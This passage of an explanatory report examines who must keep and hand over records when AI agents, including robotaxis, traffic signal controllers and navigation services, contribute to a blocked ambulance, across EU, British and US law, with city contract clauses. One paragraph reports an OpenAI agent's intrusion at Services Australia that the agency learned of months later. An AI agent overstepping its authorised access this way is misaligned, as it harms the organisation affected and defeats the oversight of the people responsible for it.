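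The navigation company's agent probably falls outside the category too, because its purpose is to choose convenient routes for customers and it does not manage the road. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, AI used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or user assistance is not a safety component. A system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health or safety. An injured person might argue that bad routes do this, but the company could reply that the car is supposed to drive safely whatever route it receives.

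### The postponement to December 2027

The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and the Act's other listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The incident-reporting rule is in a different chapter, which the regulation did not postpone, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the rule's start date as 2 August 2026. However, the duty falls only on providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until the later dates. A provider could therefore argue that Article 73 applies to nobody until then.

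A high-risk system sold before December 2027 is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers whole models, so a supplier that sold one signal controller before the deadline can keep selling identical ones afterwards. A city that buys the old model in 2028 could run it for two years without any logging duty under the Act. The operator of a private toll road might never have such a duty, as long as nobody redesigns the controller.

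### Two sets of rules at one junction

The car at the junction falls under different law. The EU approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and the AI Act leaves AI in approved vehicles to the vehicle approval rules. Even if an automated driving system is a high-risk safety component, only a few of the Act's provisions apply to it directly, and these do not include Articles 12, 14, 19, 26 or 73. Instead, the EU must take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. It treats civil aviation, including drones, in much the same way.

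The vehicle rules suit the junction better in some respects. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires the car to log requests to a remote operator and the operator's replies. National law can add further duties. Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving requires the vehicle's keeper to store data when the person supervising the vehicle intervenes, when there is an accident or near miss, and when normal operation is disrupted. A stop like car 417's would probably count as a disruption. But neither set of rules applies to the company that supplied the route.

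The July 2026 regulation moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime. The Commission must add equivalent requirements, including log retention and incident reports, to machinery law by August 2028. A pavement delivery robot that is not an approved road vehicle would probably come under these rules.

In an EU city, the junction would then look like this from December 2027:

| Agent | Rules on records | Who can demand them |
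|---|---|---|
| Signal controller | AI Act, or nothing until August 2030 if the model is older | National authority for AI products |
| Robotaxi | Vehicle approval and national law on driverless cars | Vehicle authorities |
| Ambulance service's agent | AI Act, if it helps to dispatch crews | National authority for AI products |
| Navigation agent | Probably none specific to its routes | Nobody without a contract or a court order |

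The two main regimes do not require a common identifier, so each company could meet its duties although nobody could join the records.

### What an injured person can demand

The ambulance patient has no right to inspect logs under the AI Act, but may be able to get them by suing. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability law. It covers software as well as physical goods, and makes manufacturers pay for certain harms from defective products whether or not they were careless. According to Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted*, it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. The old rules still apply to a robotaxi that entered service before then, even if it causes harm in 2029.

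The patient normally has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. As the European Parliament notes in its summary, the patient can also ask the court for access to evidence that the manufacturer holds. A claim about the junction might proceed as follows:

1. The patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as the ambulance's position record and the crew's account of the stationary car.
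2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart* adds that disclosure has to be necessary and proportionate, and that the court must protect confidential information.
3. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the car was defective.
4. If the manufacturer does comply but the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, was likely.

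The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Chambers' *Defective by Design* lists two other situations in which the court presumes a defect: an obvious malfunction in normal use, and a breach of mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered. The directive's preamble extends the second presumption to products that lack the means to log their operation when the law requires it. A manufacturer that leaves out a compulsory recorder could therefore lose on the question of whether its product was defective. This risk may be a stronger reason to build good logs than the threat of a fine, but it arises only where another law already requires logging.

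The directive may also apply to the navigation company. It treats a digital service as a component of a product if the product cannot perform one of its functions without that service, and the preamble mentions the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. The patient could sue the navigation company and ask for its delivery receipt if the routes were a component of the robotaxi, the car's manufacturer had agreed to their use, and the routes made the car defective. Otherwise, the company would not be a defendant, and the patient would have to rely on national procedure to get evidence from it.

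However, a product claim does not fit everything that went wrong. In the invented version, at least, the operator put too few people on the assistance desk, which is more a failure of organisation than a defect in the car. The patient could argue that a robotaxi is defective if it cannot clear a junction without a prompt answer from a person. If that argument fails, the patient has to prove negligence under national law, without the directive's presumptions. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped with disclosure and proof in such claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

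The patient has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months. A patient whose injury becomes clear after eight months could therefore win a disclosure order for records that the company has already lawfully deleted.

### Britain's named entities and inspectors

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a self-driving vehicle only if a company accepts responsibility for the way it drives. The Act calls this company the *authorised self-driving entity*. When a car makes trips without anyone on board who could take over, a licensed operator must also detect problems during the journey and deal with them. The fleet operator at the junction breached a similar duty. An investigator would know from the start which two parties to ask, though they may be the same company.

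Both must share information with the government. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime, with a heavier penalty if someone dies or is seriously injured.

The Act also creates inspectors to investigate incidents involving automated vehicles. Like air accident investigators, they have powers to obtain evidence, and they aim to reduce future risk rather than establish blame, which encourages people to speak openly. But their report will not decide who has to compensate the patient. For crashes, an earlier British law requires a self-driving car's insurer to compensate victims, and the insurer can then recover the money from the responsible party. It is doubtful whether a delay without a collision would count as an accident under that law.

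Most of this system was not yet in use in 2026. The government planned to open a permit scheme for passenger pilots that spring and to bring in the full Act in the second half of 2027. Under the permit scheme, a service that resembles a taxi needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. A British city can therefore refuse such a service, or try to make better records a condition of its consent.

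### Crash reports and state permits in the United States

American federal law has no equivalent of the authorised entity. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes since 2021 under a standing order. As amended in June 2025, the order requires them to report the more serious crashes of automated vehicles within five days and lesser ones monthly. The more serious crashes include those that cause a death, send someone to hospital or set off an airbag.

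The order requires companies to report to NHTSA only when there has been an impact. A company does not have to report a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance for six minutes if the robotaxi hits nothing and causes no other collision. Similarly, however many junctions were blocked during the San Francisco power cut, the order would not have required a crash report unless there was an impact.

In California, two state bodies have more direct control. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permits companies to operate driverless cars, and the Public Utilities Commission permits them to carry paying passengers. In November 2026, the state banned Waymo from driving on freeways. The state's 2024 law on emergency phone lines also gave police and emergency officials new powers from July 2026. Police can send the manufacturer a notice when a car without a driver appears to break a traffic rule. Emergency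 officials can issue an electronic geofence, after which the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. The geofence rule could have helped the ambulance crews during the power cut if it had been in force.

The three systems would treat the junction very differently:

| | Britain, once the Act fully applies | US federal order | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Authorised entity and licensed operator | Companies that NHTSA names in the order | Permit holder |
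| What starts an inquiry | Inspectors' choice, or a suspected breach of conditions | A crash | A crash, a police notice or a regulator's concern |
| Car that delays an ambulance without a crash | Inspectors could investigate | No report | Police notice possible; regulators may ask for data |
| City's power over the service | Consent for services like taxis | None | Comments to regulators, and emergency geofences |

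### How little American cities control

San Francisco runs its streets, traffic signals and ambulances, but it cannot refuse a robotaxi permit or attach conditions to one. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. The city's fire and transport departments had objected because the cars interfered with emergency crews. The city could take its objections to the regulators or to court. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to give figures, and the city's supervisors could not compel them to.

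Texas went further with a 2017 law that forbids cities to regulate automated vehicles at all. There are reasonable arguments for having one set of rules across a state. A robotaxi company could not easily redesign its logs for every suburb, and a city might use safety rules to protect its taxi drivers. But these arguments do not explain why the state should keep the data from cities, which need it because they have to send the ambulances.

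Los Angeles could demand trip data from scooter companies because it issued their permits. To get similar leverage over robotaxis, cities have to use property they own. San Francisco owns its airport, and Waymo needed a permit from the airport to serve passengers there. Such a permit can require records of what happens at the airport, but it is a weaker basis for demanding the assistance log of a car stuck across town.

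### Three cases in which the company held the evidence

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise met regulators the next day and showed them a video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later said it had not been shown the dragging and had learned of it from another agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

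A law firm that Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired to investigate reported that staff had intended to rely on the video to show what had happened. Connection problems may have kept the officials from seeing all of it, and the staff did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise's written crash reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA, $112,500 to the state commission and a $500,000 criminal fine for the false report. Losing the permits did far more damage than these penalties, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

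The case supports giving regulators the complete recording immediately, with a written description of what the car did. It also shows the importance of being able to suspend a permit, which California could do but San Francisco could not.

*Benavides v. Tesla* was about a driver-assistance system, so a person was responsible for the driving throughout. In April 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing next to it. Minutes after the crash, the Tesla sent a package of data to the company's servers and deleted its own copy. For years, Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it could not find the data. An expert working for the victims then recovered traces of the data from the car's computer, which showed that Tesla had received it. Tesla acknowledged that the data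 had been on its servers but denied hiding anything on purpose.

In August 2025, a jury found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver responsible for the rest. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

American courts allow broad demands for evidence, including from companies that nobody has sued, so a patient in this position in Florida would start with a stronger legal position than one in Europe. Even so, the Tesla case shows that a claim can depend heavily on a company's search of its own servers. Claimants also have to know what to ask for. A public list of the records that each model creates and uploads would have helped, as would a receipt held by a third party, such as a hash of the upload. The new European presumption might have put pressure on Tesla earlier, but a court can apply it only if satisfied that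 the company has failed to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, which was the point in dispute.

The third case is the OpenAI agent's intrusion at Services Australia, which the agency learned of only about three months later, when OpenAI reported it. McMullen sensibly concludes that governments need to hold their own records, so that an investigation does not depend on the account of the supplier whose agent was involved. Either Services Australia's records did not show the intrusion, or nobody recognised it in them.

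A reporting deadline would not necessarily have helped. The EU's deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a developer that fails to notice what its agent did has not missed one. The developer also reports to a regulator, not necessarily to the organisation its agent affected. The law would be more useful if it required companies to notify the affected organisation directly, and soon enough for that organisation to save its own logs.

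### What a city can put in its contracts

A city has most influence over the systems it buys. In March 2025, procurement specialists working with the European Commission published revised model clauses for public purchases of AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The topics covered include record-keeping, human oversight and audits. The clauses are voluntary, but a city that uses them now can get much of what the AI Act will require only from December 2027 or, for older models, August 2030.

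For the signal controller, the city could add clauses like these (the time limits are suggestions):

| Clause | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The supplier copies each log entry to a store that the city controls, within one minute | The supplier holds the only record |
| The city keeps the event log for three years, and either side can suspend deletion after an incident | The records disappear before an injured person can sue |
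| The supplier reports any unauthorised act by its agents within 24 hours of discovering it, and names everyone affected | The city learns of an intrusion months later |
| The supplier preserves the software version for replay and asks before changing it after an incident | A repair destroys the evidence |
| The same duties bind every subcontractor | The trail stops at a company that the city did not hire |

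The longer retention period is affordable, because three years of events from all the agents in the invented city would fit on about 120 large hard drives. The signal controller's log would take up only part of that space.

A contract also lets the city check human oversight before it pays. For example, it can ask the supplier to run an overload exercise and refuse delivery if nobody can switch the controller to its fixed timetable. A large supplier may reject a small city's terms, in which case the city could buy jointly with others.

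None of this binds a company that sells nothing to the city. The robotaxi operator carries passengers for its own profit, and the navigation company works for the operator. At the junction, the city could set duties for one of the four agents and negotiate with the ambulance service about another. For the remaining two, it would need a permit condition or the operator's goodwill.

### Public registers and the U4SSC toolbox

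Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their algorithms in 2020. Residents can look up what a listed system does, what data it uses and whom to contact. The registers also help investigators, who otherwise have to discover that a system exists before asking for its logs. A better entry would also include the software version, the duties in force, how long the city keeps the records and who can stop the system.

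In *Dutch Comfort* (2021), Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen objected that the two cities' registers listed only a small number of systems, and that such registers encourage what they called "ethics theater". Registers can also be out of date, and a description of a system does not prove how it behaved at a particular time. Private fleets appear in a city's register only if their operators agree.

The EU's public database will not fill this gap for traffic systems. Under the European Commission's text of Article 26, a public authority must not use a high-risk system that should be in the database but isn't. The Act requires providers to register critical-infrastructure systems at national level instead, so a resident searching the EU database would not find the city's signal controller. Secrecy may protect the controller from attackers, but the city could still publish who runs it and how residents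 can complain.

In November 2026, the United Nations launched a toolbox for cities through its initiative United for Smart Sustainable Cities (U4SSC). IT-Online reports four core rules:

- Start with the city's problem, not the technology.
- Keep public decisions under meaningful human control.
- Strengthen safeguards as the possible impact grows.
- Accept that deciding not to use AI can be the responsible choice.

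The toolbox also has questions that are worth settling before a city signs a contract: who is accountable for a system's decisions, how to monitor it, and when to change course or stop using it. If San Francisco's officials had asked these questions about their own signals, they might have written better plans for a power cut. But the toolbox is guidance, so it cannot compel a supplier to hand over a log. Its questions are also about projects that a city chooses, and San Francisco did not choose its robotaxis. The rule about meaningful human control also needs a test, such as the mix of good and bad proposals that shows whether reviewers are paying attention. Without a test, a city could satisfy the rule by adding a signature at the end.

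### Harms that fall between regulators

Suppose every authority in the EU version of the junction does its job. The vehicle authority finds that the car stopped safely, as its approval required. The AI authority finds that the signal controller published a correct closure notice. Neither has a reason to examine the navigation company, and nobody is responsible for finding out why the notice did not reach the car, so the next ambulance would still be stuck even if all the findings were accurate.

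The July 2026 regulation puts the AI Office, part of the European Commission, in sole charge of supervising an AI system when the same company made both the system and the general-purpose model under it, except in critical infrastructure and regulated products. The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to preserve data, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. It would supervise the navigation company's agent if the company built it on its own general-purpose model, while a national authority would do so if the company used another company's model. Either supervisor would have few duties to enforce, because the agent is probably not high-risk.

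Some harms come from the number of agents on the road. In an invented example, five fleets each have 60 cars in a district, and each has shown its regulator that it can clear 60 stopped cars in ten minutes. If all five plans rely on the same tow-truck company, they will fail together when 300 cars stop at once. A regulator that approves each plan separately would not notice this. Electricity networks deal with this kind of problem by making one operator responsible for balancing the whole grid and allowing it to limit what others connect. City streets have a traffic authority, but in much of the United States it cannot limit the number of robotaxis or order them to leave before an emergency begins.

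Shared suppliers create a similar risk. If the five fleets buy their routes from one navigation company, a single error in its map could send all of them into the same closed street. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act offers a model. Since January 2025, it has let financial regulators directly supervise technology companies that many banks depend on. With the same power over a navigation company that serves several fleets, a transport authority could require it to read closure feeds and keep delivery receipts, which no city can do by contract.

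Investigators need the power to follow an incident across sectors. Britain's inspectors come closest, because they can start from what happened on the road and are not limited to checking one product against its approval, but they can act only if an automated vehicle is involved. If a faulty maintenance program and a grid controller together blacked out the traffic signals at a hospital, and every vehicle in the queue had a human driver, these inspectors could not investigate. A city could ask its government for a body that can demand records from anyone whose agent affected a public emergency, whether or not they had a permit, a contract or a product on the high-risk list.
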